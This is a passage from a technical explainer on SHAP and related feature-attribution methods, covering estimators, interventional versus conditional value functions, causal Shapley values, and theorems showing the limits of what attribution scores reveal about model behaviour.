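These weights depend on how many features are in the group, not on closeness to the input as in LIME. At a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the healthy person a weight of 0.14, whereas Kernel SHAP gives the healthy person infinite weight, the same as the patient. With ten features, a group of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a group of five gets about 0.0014. Of these, the nearly empty and nearly full groups get the most weight, and they are where the effect of adding or removing a single feature is easiest to see. SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but it does so using groups that range from the baseline to the full input.

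With many features, Kernel SHAP runs the regression on a random sample of groups, and its scores approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee tested how quickly this happens on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. They explained one input for each tree and repeated the estimate 200 times at every sample size. For the feature they plotted, Kernel SHAP needed fewer model runs than an older sampling method to reach a given accuracy. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values. This is expected because LIME uses different weights, so it isn't evidence that LIME described the trees less faithfully. Two inputs are very little evidence about speed, but later, larger benchmarks confirmed that the regression is efficient.

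### Permutation sampling, Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

Permutation sampling follows the definition more directly. It draws a random order, starts from the baseline, switches on the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. Averaging each feature's changes over many orders gives its score. With 20 features, each order requires 19 new evaluations of v, since the baseline and the full input only need to be evaluated once, so 1,000 orders take about 19,000. The changes along any order add up to the total difference in output between the input and the baseline, so the scores satisfy completeness even when they are individually inaccurate.

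Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling work without any assumptions about the model's structure, but both can require a lot of computation because a single evaluation of v may take many runs of the model. In Fumagalli and colleagues' tests on tabular data, for instance, v(S) was an average over 50 rows.

Chen and colleagues compared estimators on models made of 100 boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones). A version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on data sets with 10 and 79 features. On one with 280 features, the fastest methods estimated each feature separately and used more model runs for features whose effects varied most. Many of the 280 features probably had little effect, and these methods quickly stop using runs on such features.

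Tree SHAP avoids sampling but needs access to the model's internal structure. Whether an input reaches a given leaf of a decision tree depends only on the features tested on the way there. The algorithm can therefore solve a small game at each leaf, with only those features as players, and add up the results across the leaves and, for a forest, across the trees. One version, Interventional Tree SHAP, fills in the missing features from a set of baseline rows. It computes exact scores for that value function in time proportional to the size of the tree multiplied by the number of rows.

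The other version, Path-dependent Tree SHAP, needs no baseline rows. When it reaches a test on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. For a tree with L leaves and depth H, the running time grows as LH². Chen and colleagues classify it as a biased estimate of the model's average prediction given the known features, because the tree's branches only roughly reflect how features are related in the data. Both versions give the same answer every time, so repeating the calculation will not reveal this bias.

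Deep SHAP is a fast way to approximate SHAP values for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activations on the input with those on a reference input. Deep SHAP divides each simple component's change in output among that component's inputs, converts the results into multipliers, and combines the multipliers from the output back to the features. This takes far fewer runs of the network than sampling, but it assumes that the features are independent and that the network behaves linearly between the reference input and the actual input.

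This can cause errors even in a single artificial neuron, such as one that computes max(0, 2u + v − 2), where u and v are again 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Between the baseline and the input, the sum inside the brackets rises by 3, from −2 to 1, while the output rises by 1. Deep SHAP therefore multiplies each feature's part of that rise by 1/3, which gives u a score of 2/3 and v a score of 1/3. The neuron max(0, u + v − 1) has the same output in all four cases, but Deep SHAP gives each of its features ½, so the scores depend on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

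### Faster and more accurate estimators

Much of the recent progress in sampling comes from paired sampling, in which the estimator evaluates each group of features together with the group made up of all the others. This had worked well for years without a full explanation. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that it makes Kernel SHAP exact if features interact only in pairs and there are enough samples to determine the regression. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, extended the result by showing that, for every value function, paired Kernel SHAP gives the same scores as a regression that includes a term for every pair of features. With 100 features, that regression would need 4,950 pair terms. The time to solve a regression grows with the square of the number of terms, so leaving them out saves a lot of computation.

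PolySHAP fits terms for larger groups, which makes the estimates more accurate. But 100 features form 161,700 groups of three, far too many for an ordinary regression. OddSHAP, introduced in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, therefore skips the even part of the value function, uses boosted trees to find the most important odd terms, and fits only those. The table gives its average squared error and those of three other estimators, with roughly 100 evaluations of v per feature.

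| Estimator | Sentiment classifier, 14 features | Cancer data, 30 features | Crime data, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| Regression MSR | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |

Leverage SHAP improves how Kernel SHAP chooses which groups to sample. Regression MSR fits boosted trees to the sampled values, calculates the trees' exact Shapley values, and then corrects for the trees' errors. With 10,000 evaluations, OddSHAP's error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's on the data sets compared. A method that ignores all interactions of five or more features was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models but much less accurate on neural networks, where such interactions matter more. OddSHAP also needs enough evaluations to find the important terms,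 and its own computing time grows with the cube of the number of terms unless the user limits how many it fits.

The newest of these estimators, *ShapleyOG* (2026), does better when evaluations are scarce. It models the odd part of the value function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a whole function from a few points. With 256 evaluations, its average rank among seven estimators was 1.4, against 2.6 for OddSHAP and 3.1 for Leverage SHAP, though ranks do not show how much smaller the error was.

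These benchmarks measure how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley values of a chosen value function. A lower error does not make the estimate a more faithful description of the model's behaviour. OddSHAP achieves its accuracy partly by leaving out behaviour that SHAP values cannot express.

The number of features is the main obstacle to using SHAP on language models. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, where one image can take up more than a thousand tokens (the units of text or image that the model processes). Kernel SHAP can need thousands of runs to explain one answer, so they trained a second, smaller network, Seq2SHAP, to predict the SHAP scores from the model's internal state. Explaining a new answer then takes two runs of the original model and one of the small network, which is 187 times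 faster than Kernel SHAP. However, training Seq2SHAP requires many Kernel SHAP estimates, and the method needs access to the model's internals.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used the scores to measure how far the text of a question pushes a model towards the answer it would give without the image. On a benchmark of this bias, nine models together got 96% of the questions right in the tenth of cases with the lowest measured bias, and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The scores are evidently related to when these models fail, which supports using them as a warning signal. That use requires less accuracy than scoring every token correctly.

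Language models that choose their words partly at random raise another difficulty. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values assume the same input always produces the same output. If the model gives one answer for "cough alone" when the analyst measures the fever's effect and a different answer when the analyst measures the cough's, the two scores may not sum to the right total. Whether the guarantees hold depends on how the software handles repeated runs.

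### Interactions at scale

Interaction scores would show the −8, but the number of possible interactions grows so quickly that earlier methods could handle only about 20 features. SPEX, Kang and colleagues' method, reached about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to hide. It can then decode the few large interactions from the model's outputs. SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than additive methods. It needs around 20,000 model runs for an input of 100 features.

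ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group of words has an important joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. On average, it was about 15% to 25% more faithful than Lasso. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept getting more accurate, but Lasso stopped improving. That plateau is good evidence that Lasso's additive scores were missing part of these models' behaviour, and that too few samples were not the only problem.

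*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but calculates the interaction scores from them faster and can correct for the trees' errors. Across 54 data sets it had lower error, often by orders of magnitude, than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best methods for small and large numbers of runs respectively. Without the correction, ProxySHAP works with more than 1,000 features. The correction helps mainly below about 30 features. With more features or larger interactions, it can add more noise than it removes. In a test on an image-and-text model, it made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

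A full set of interaction scores is also much harder to read than a list of features. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of their explanations. That is a small share of the possible terms, but still a lot for a person to take in. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing interactions by hand can be slow.

### The human and image tests of 2017

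Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with two user studies and a test on images. In the image test, they looked for the pixels that made a network trained on handwritten digits classify an 8 as an 8 and not a 3. They masked 20% of the pixels, chosen by each method's scores, and measured how far the network's output shifted from 8 towards 3. Over 20 random images, masking based on methods closer to Shapley values produced larger shifts. This test at least checks the scores against the network's behaviour, but it covers only one network and one pair of digits. Kernel SHAP and LIME also each had 50,000 samples per image, far more than most users would run.

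The user studies measured how people prefer to share credit. Thirty people judged the sickness score, and another 52 divided the $5 among the three men. In both studies, SHAP matched the most common answer much better than the other methods did. Lundberg and Lee compared each method only with that answer, and the published charts do not show how many people gave a different one.

The study would not have tested faithfulness even if all thirty participants had agreed. If they had all preferred to give each symptom −3, the model would still have produced the same four outputs. A test of faithfulness would have hidden those outputs from the participants, shown them the two scores of +1, and asked what would happen if the fever came down. Anyone who relied on those scores would say that the model's output falls to 1, but it rises to 5.

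## What it means to remove a feature

Most models need a value for every feature, so LIME and SHAP cannot remove a feature and must replace its value instead. This is easy for fever in the sickness score, because "no fever" is an ordinary input that also means absence. But every patient has an age, so removing age means substituting another age, and the scores LIME and SHAP assign depend on which one is used.

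### Three ways to fill the gap

In SHAP, the choice of replacement for the removed features determines the value function v(S). Let R be the features outside S, x the input to explain, and X a random row of the data. Three definitions of v(S) are common.

A fixed baseline takes the missing values from one reference input, x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

The interventional (or marginal) expectation takes them from random rows of the data, regardless of the known values, and averages the outputs:

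v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional (or observational) expectation also averages, but only over rows that agree with the input on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with age and possession of a driving licence. To fill in the licence column for a twelve-year-old, the interventional method gives her a licence as often as people in the data have one, while the conditional method never gives her one. The two methods agree if the features are independent, because the known values then carry no information about the missing ones.

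Even the sickness score gives several answers. Imagine a clinic where a quarter of the patients have neither symptom, a quarter have only a fever, a quarter have only a cough, and a quarter have both. For the patient with both symptoms, whose output is 2, the Shapley values are:

| Stand-in for missing symptoms | Output for the stand-in | Fever's score | Cough's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 0 | +1 | +1 |
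| Person with only a cough | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Person with only a fever | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Random patients from the clinic | 3 (average) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The interventional score in the last row is the average of the fixed-baseline scores over everyone in the clinic, including the patients with both symptoms, who contribute zeros. Fever and cough are independent in this clinic, so the conditional scores are also −0.5.

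The −3 that the nurse needed in the first section is therefore also a Shapley value. Its baseline is someone who differs from the patient only in the fever. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest using baselines this way when a bank has refused someone a loan. If the baseline matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as her age, only the features she can change receive scores. They concede that choosing a baseline takes thought and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case, they suggest averaging over many baselines.

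Small differences in procedure also change the scores. Suppose two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, and the model multiplies them. The average output is ½ if the analyst draws whole rows from the data, but ¼ if she draws each column separately. SHAP scores sum to the output minus this average, so for an input of two 1s, where the output is 1, they sum to ½ in the first case and ¾ in the second. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that SHAP's uniqueness theorem is meaningless because so many versions exist. At the least, the theorem cannot justify a set of scores unless the reader knows which value function produced them. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the value function and the reference along with the scores.

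### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The interventional and conditional definitions give different results when features are correlated. For example, the model f = x1 receives a second feature, x2, and ignores it. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 for the input being explained.

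| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional definition, x1 adds 1 whether it arrives first or second, and x2 adds nothing, so their scores are 1 and 0. Under the conditional definition, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.9. So x1 adds 1 if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives second, for a score of 0.55. Feature x2 adds 0.9 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, for a score of 0.45, even though the model never reads it.

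The score for x2 can also be negative. By Rozenfeld's general formula for two correlated features, if x2 were −1 and x1 still 1, the conditional scores would be 1.45 for x1 and −0.45 for x2.

Giving x2 credit is consistent with the rule that a player who never changes the total gets nothing, because the rule applies to the value function, not the model. In the conditional game, x2 changes the total, since knowing it improves a guess at the output.

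Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that such scores are a mistake. A model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so one should measure an input's importance by imagining setting it by hand. Setting x2 by hand leaves x1 unchanged, so x1 should keep its usual distribution. Averaging the model's output over that distribution gives the interventional expectation. By contrast, observing that x2 is 1 also gives evidence about x1, so a score for x2 based on this observation includes some of x1's influence.

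Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation and used the interventional expectation as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional expectation, and that attempts to approximate the conditional one more closely made SHAP worse. Because Kernel SHAP uses the interventional expectation, it gives x2 a score of 0. Path-dependent Tree SHAP also gives 0 to a feature that no tree uses, because the trees hold no information about it.

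The same effect appears in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional scores. They warn that in a fairness audit, such a score could lead people to believe a model uses a feature that it doesn't.

Other researchers want this sensitivity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe redlining, in which a neighbourhood stands in for race. A lending model that uses only the neighbourhood gives race an interventional score of zero, even if its decisions follow racial lines closely. A conditional score for race would reveal that pattern, but not whether the model used race itself or the neighbourhood. A court might need to know both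 that the decisions follow racial lines and which input the model used.

Kjersti Aas, a statistician who helped develop methods for estimating conditional scores, favours them. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), Olsen, Glad and colleagues, including Aas, write that treating dependent features as independent can produce incorrect explanations of real data.

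Experiments have not settled the matter, because each side measures error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with linear models and correlated features, taking the correct score to be each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. They found interventional scores much closer to this value, which is what the interventional definition gives for any linear model. Olsen and colleagues measure how accurately a method estimates conditional expectations, and by that standard interventional scores are bound to look biased.

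According to Rozenfeld, a group that included Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2020 that interventional scores be used when the aim is to be "true to the model" and conditional scores when it is to be "true to the data". For faithfulness, this favours the interventional definition, since a faithful account of f = x1 should not credit x2. But interventional scores can be unfaithful in another way.

### Inputs unlike any in the data

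In the example with correlation 0.9, when x1 is 1, x2 falls below 0 in only about 2% of real cases. The interventional method draws x2 without regard to x1, so it falls below 0 half the time. Many of the model's inputs are therefore off-distribution, or unlike those it was trained on or will be used on. This does no harm if the model is f = x1, but a trained network or forest may behave strangely on such inputs because its training never penalised it for doing so.

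Some of these inputs are impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a data set whose third column is the product of the first two. The interventional method measures what the first two columns contribute without the third by filling in the third from other rows, so the value almost never equals the product. The method then uses the model's output for that impossible input to compute the score for a real one.

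An example based on one from Janzing and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. Four models all output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so they agree on every input that occurs and differ only on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. The scores below are for the input (1, 1), with x1's score first.

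| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only x1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Reads only x2 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Multiplies them | 0 | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Erratic on (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 2.75 and −2.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The interventional scores correctly distinguish the model that uses x1 from the one that uses x2. For the erratic model, however, they mostly reflect its output on an input it will never receive. The conditional scores avoid this problem because they depend only on how the models behave on inputs that occur in the data, but this also makes them identical for all four models.

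Which failure is worse depends partly on whether the correlation will last. If x1 and x2 begin to take different values after the model is deployed, the predictions of the models in the table will start to differ, and someone with only the conditional scores would have had no warning. If the two features are equal by definition, nobody needs to know what the model would predict for (1, 0).

LIME has the same weakness, and its distance weights do not remove it. Suppose LIME explains a prediction about a 40-year-old with a driving licence. Changing only the age can produce a twelve-year-old with a licence, which is impossible, while changing both columns can produce a twelve-year-old without one. If distance depends on the number of columns changed, then at a kernel width of 1 the twelve-year-old with a licence gets a weight of 0.37 and the one without gets 0.14. LIME's surrogate may therefore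 fit the perturbations well but mainly describe the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the real data.

Images have no impossible combinations of this simple kind, but a photograph with patches painted over is still unlike the photographs in most training sets. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog". If the analyst uses black as the baseline, the explanation for a real dog may largely reflect how the classifier handles black pixels. The example illustrates a concern of Christopher Frye and colleagues, who proposed estimating conditional values instead, so that the model is evaluated on inputs close to real data.

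Off-distribution behaviour is also a reason for caution when the model's developer has an interest in the result. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can build a model whose LIME and SHAP explanations omit the feature it relies on.

Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise, a value function that uses both the model's output and how common the input is in the data. This limits the influence of the model's behaviour in regions with little data. They prove that it is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms they wrote for the purpose, but the resulting scores lack some properties of fixed-baseline Shapley values.

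Rozenfeld regards extrapolation as a practical problem that analysts can often reduce, but sees a basic error in the conditional approach. His view is reasonable when the model behaves smoothly just outside its data. The erratic model in the table shows why an analyst should check for smoothness first, for example by testing whether the scores change when the replacement values come only from similar rows.

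### Copies of a feature

Another drawback of conditional scores is that duplicating a column can change them, as Kumar and colleagues show. In the clinic example, fever and cough each score −0.5. Suppose we add a column for "temperature above 38 °C" that always agrees with the fever column. The model, the patients and the outputs stay the same, but the game now has three players instead of two, so the conditional scores become −0.83 for the cough and −0.08 each for the fever and its copy.

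The fever and its copy now have a combined score of −0.17, compared with −0.5 for the fever alone, and the cough seems to matter much more than before. This is because the fever's information is now usually added before the cough's, since either of two columns contains it. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different figures because one listed a sensitive feature and a perfect proxy for it separately.

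If the model does not use the copy, interventional scores stay at −0.5, −0.5 and 0. If it uses both columns, the interventional method has to evaluate it on patients who have both a fever and a normal temperature. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two definitions a catch-22 and take it as a reason to doubt that Shapley values are a good general measure of importance. Their examples also fit a narrower conclusion, that the scores are hard to interpret when features overlap heavily and that merging or dropping redundant columns before choosing a definition reduces the problem.

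### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Janzing and colleagues' argument concerns changes to a model's inputs, not to the things those inputs describe. Editing the temperature in a spreadsheet leaves the season column the same, whereas a change of season in the world usually changes the temperature.

Causal Shapley values count these knock-on effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

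v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

where "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the features in S to their values instead of merely observing them. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for setting the model's inputs. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the features in the world, so everything that those features cause changes too. A feature's score can then be split into a direct effect, through the model's own use of it, and an indirect effect, through other features that it influences.

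The scores therefore depend on which features cause which. For f = x1, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 raises the expected value of x1 to 0.9, so x2 gets credit indirectly even though f does not use it. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 does not change x1.

| Method and assumption | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.55 | 0.45 |
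| Causal, x2 causes x1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Causal, x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, common cause | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, x2 causes x1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric, x1 causes x2 | 1 | 0 |

Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. These values assign all the credit for an indirect effect to the original cause.

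The two asymmetric rows average to 0.55 and 0.45, the conditional scores. Rozenfeld proved that this holds for any model with two features, and concludes that the conditional method mistakes correlation for causation in both directions. The criticism is decisive against interpreting a conditional score as the effect of changing a feature. It has less force against interpreting the score as a measure of how informative the feature's value is about the output, because that interpretation is not causal.

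Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, when the temperature was about 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional values were nearly the same for both days, with most of the attribution going to temperature. The causal values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, and they differed between the days because 13 °C is cool for October and mild for December.

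They consider this explanation more sensible, drawing on psychological theories of how people assign causes. Their argument concerns plausibility, and they call for user studies themselves. The interventional explanation is accurate about the model, which gave similar predictions for similar temperatures, but it leaves out why the temperature was what it was, which is a fact about the weather and not the model.

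Causal values also require knowledge that neither the model nor the data supply. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to give a rough causal order of the features and to judge whether features at the same level influence one another or share a hidden cause. Kumar and colleagues see asymmetric values' dependence on such knowledge as a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that analysts who leave out causal assumptions still make them implicitly. Asymmetric values can be especially sensitive to the assumed order. In one of Heskes and colleagues' examples, two features each scored ¼, but assuming a causal order between them changed the scores to 0 and ½, even though the causal link had zero strength.

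None of these methods measures a feature's effect on the real outcome. Suppose a nurse gives the sickness patient a drug that lowers his fever but not his cough. The model's output rises from 2 to 5, but the drug did not necessarily make him sicker. Causal Shapley values would also count any effect of the fever on the cough, but they would still describe a change in the model's prediction. Measuring the drug's effect on patients requires a study of people who take it.

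### Estimating conditional values

Interventional values are easy to calculate, since the analyst only needs to copy values from other rows. Conditional values require knowing how every group of features depends on every other, and ten features form 1,024 groups.

The obvious method is to average the model's outputs over rows that match the input on the known features. It fails when columns hold precise measurements, because no other row matches. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the input itself, so the first feature fixed gets credit for the whole difference between the model's output and the average. Averaged over all orders, the features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make the features' scores equal for every patient. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to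 be.

An analyst can also estimate the conditional expectation by regression, training a second model to predict the first one's output from the known features alone. This works because the conditional expectation is the prediction from those features with the smallest average squared error. Yeh and colleagues warn that a very flexible second model may memorise the data, which brings back the problem of exact matches.

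Olsen and colleagues compared six classes of method and recommended assuming a particular distribution, such as the normal, when the analyst can specify it almost correctly. Otherwise, they recommended either a model that generates realistic values or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Training a separate regression for each group of features was often accurate but slow.

Tabular foundation models have recently made that approach much faster. These networks are trained in advance on many different tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without further training. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) used one called TabPFN, which had been trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. For each group of features, they gave TabPFN those columns and the black box's outputs, and had it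 predict the output for new rows.

The error here is the average squared difference between the black box's output and the estimated v(S). Even a perfect estimate has some error, because a few known features rarely determine the output. On a dataset of measurements of abalone, a shellfish, with eight features, TabPFN's error was 1.142, compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method. TabPFN took about four minutes instead of twelve hours, though it ran on a GPU and the earlier method on a CPU. Interventional values, used as estimates of the conditional ones, had an error of 9.144. The two definitions give very different values here because the numerical features have an average correlation of 0.89.

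TabPFN was less accurate when the black box was built from decision trees, whose outputs jump at thresholds. For a random forest trained on wine data, its error was 0.129, about 80% higher than the 0.071 of a regression that itself used random forests. Olsen and Christensen nonetheless describe the loss of accuracy on tree-based models as slight. In simulations with normally distributed features, methods that correctly assumed that distribution were also more accurate than TabPFN.

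The number of feature groups is still an obstacle. With 14 features, there are 16,384 groups, and TabPFN took about three days to explain 162 predictions. Olsen and Christensen compare this with 35 days for tree-based regression. They used small tables so that they could evaluate every group. For larger tables, analysts would have to sample the groups, which adds further error.

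## What an attribution score does and does not say about the model

People are likely to conclude from a positive score that more of the feature would raise the output, and from a zero that the feature does not matter, and they act on these conclusions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work on cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival.

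A feature can have a positive SHAP score even when removing it would raise the output. In the sickness score example, SHAP gives the fever +1, but removing it raises the output by 3. Removing a feature can also change the output when its SHAP score is zero. If a patient with both symptoms scored 0 instead of 2, each symptom would add 5 when it came first and subtract 5 when it came second, so its SHAP score would be 0, but removing either symptom would still raise the output by 5.

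Two counterexamples do not show whether a more careful reader of the scores could avoid such mistakes, so Bilodeau and colleagues asked how well anyone could do using only the scores.

### The inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a statistical test. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower a loan model's output, with everything else unchanged. The null hypothesis is that the output rises, and the alternative is that it falls. The user can apply any rule to this applicant's attribution scores to decide whether to keep or reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both on whichever model the rule handles least well.

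A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of ½. One who always rejects has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For every rule of this kind, specificity equals 1 minus sensitivity. The theorem is that a rule based on the scores of a complete and linear attribution method can do no better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, as in SHAP. Linearity requires that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME and the plain gradient do not have both, so the theorem does not cover them.

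The theorem also requires that the feature vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in any given way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition when the behaviour within the range is piecewise linear. Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result for interventional SHAP scores and expect a similar one for conditional scores, which would need a different proof.

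For linear models, which do not meet the richness condition, SHAP scores do determine how the output responds to each feature, but their sign can mislead. If a model subtracts one point for each year of age, a patient ten years younger than average gets a SHAP score of +10 for age, even though growing older would lower the output. To recover the effect of −1 per year, the user has to divide the score by the difference between the patient's age and the average, which is −10 here.

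### One score for opposite behaviour

The proof exploits the part of the baseline that lies far from the input. Suppose a feature z is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in the baseline data, the input has z = 0, and the user wants to know about changes of up to 0.2. Here are three models that depend only on z:

| Range of z | Rising model | Flat model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
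| −0.2 to 0.2 | z | 0 | −z |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.2 + b(z − 0.2) | b(z − 0.2) | −0.2 + b(z − 0.2) |

All three models output 0 for the input and average 0.16b over the baseline, so by completeness each gets a score of −0.16b. If b is 0, every score is 0, even for the two models that respond to the feature. If b is −6.25, every score is +1, even for the model whose output falls. The score depends only on b, the slope beyond 0.2, where the user is not interested in the model's behavior.

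A user who sees +1 rejects "it rises" with the same probability h for both the rising model and the falling model. The specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and the sensitivity at most h, which gives the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can build such a pair of models for any two local behaviours and any score. They acknowledge that any short summary will fit many different models, but they show that these models can differ in exactly the respect that the user wants to know about.

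The gradient at the input distinguishes the three models, since it is 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably identifies whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can still do no better than guessing. But the gradient only describes the model's behavior near the input, so it would not reveal the steep slope beyond 0.2.

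An obvious reply is that users do not meet models chosen to defeat them. A worst case over a rich class of models leaves open that the scores are informative about most of the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a much simpler class, models of the form

f(x) = a·xⁿ − x

where n is at least 2 and a comes at random from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1, with a baseline in which x averages 0 and xⁿ has an average m between ½ and 1. The SHAP score is then a(1 − m) − 1, and the slope at the input is na − 1. The two have different signs whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For n = 2, m = 0.75 and a = 1, for example, the output rises with a slope of 1 but the score is −0.75.

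That interval always contains the range from ½ to 2, so the sign is wrong at least 28.6% of the time, but less than half the time because a is positive in only half of the draws. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the failure does not require very flexible models. But Bilodeau and colleagues chose the formula, the input and the baseline, so the error rate for real networks could be higher or lower.

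### Tests on trained networks

They then tested whether the scores work better on networks trained in the usual way. They used five tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age) and three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, and animals and vehicles). On each data set they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test inputs. To measure how a network actually responded to a feature, they ran it on 20 copies of the input with that feature moved up or down by up to a tenth of its range.

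One task was recourse, which means finding a change that would get a person a better decision. The user had to predict whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it, and answered yes if the score was above some threshold. The other task was to identify features that the output was sensitive to, such as a watermark on an X-ray that the model ought to ignore. The user judged this by the score's absolute value. The correct answer was "sensitive" if the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparison cases. Bilodeau and colleagues repeated each test with 40 thresholds, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain the results.

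SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature at its minimum, but was often near chance with either. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but a user could not have told from the scores when they had. No method did clearly better than guessing on images.

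The results on tables are strong evidence against using SHAP scores to predict the effect of a moderate change, since the networks were ordinary and the findings were similar for ranges from 1% to 50%. The image results are less informative because each feature was a single pixel, and few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. Bilodeau and colleagues also used a SHAP approximation for these images that blocks out groups of pixels, so the test does not show how well scores for whole patches would answer questions about patches. LIME's good results may not carry over to the standard software for tables, which samples from each column's whole range, because Bilodeau and colleagues sampled actual feature values from a narrow bell curve around the input.

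### Querying the model about the change itself

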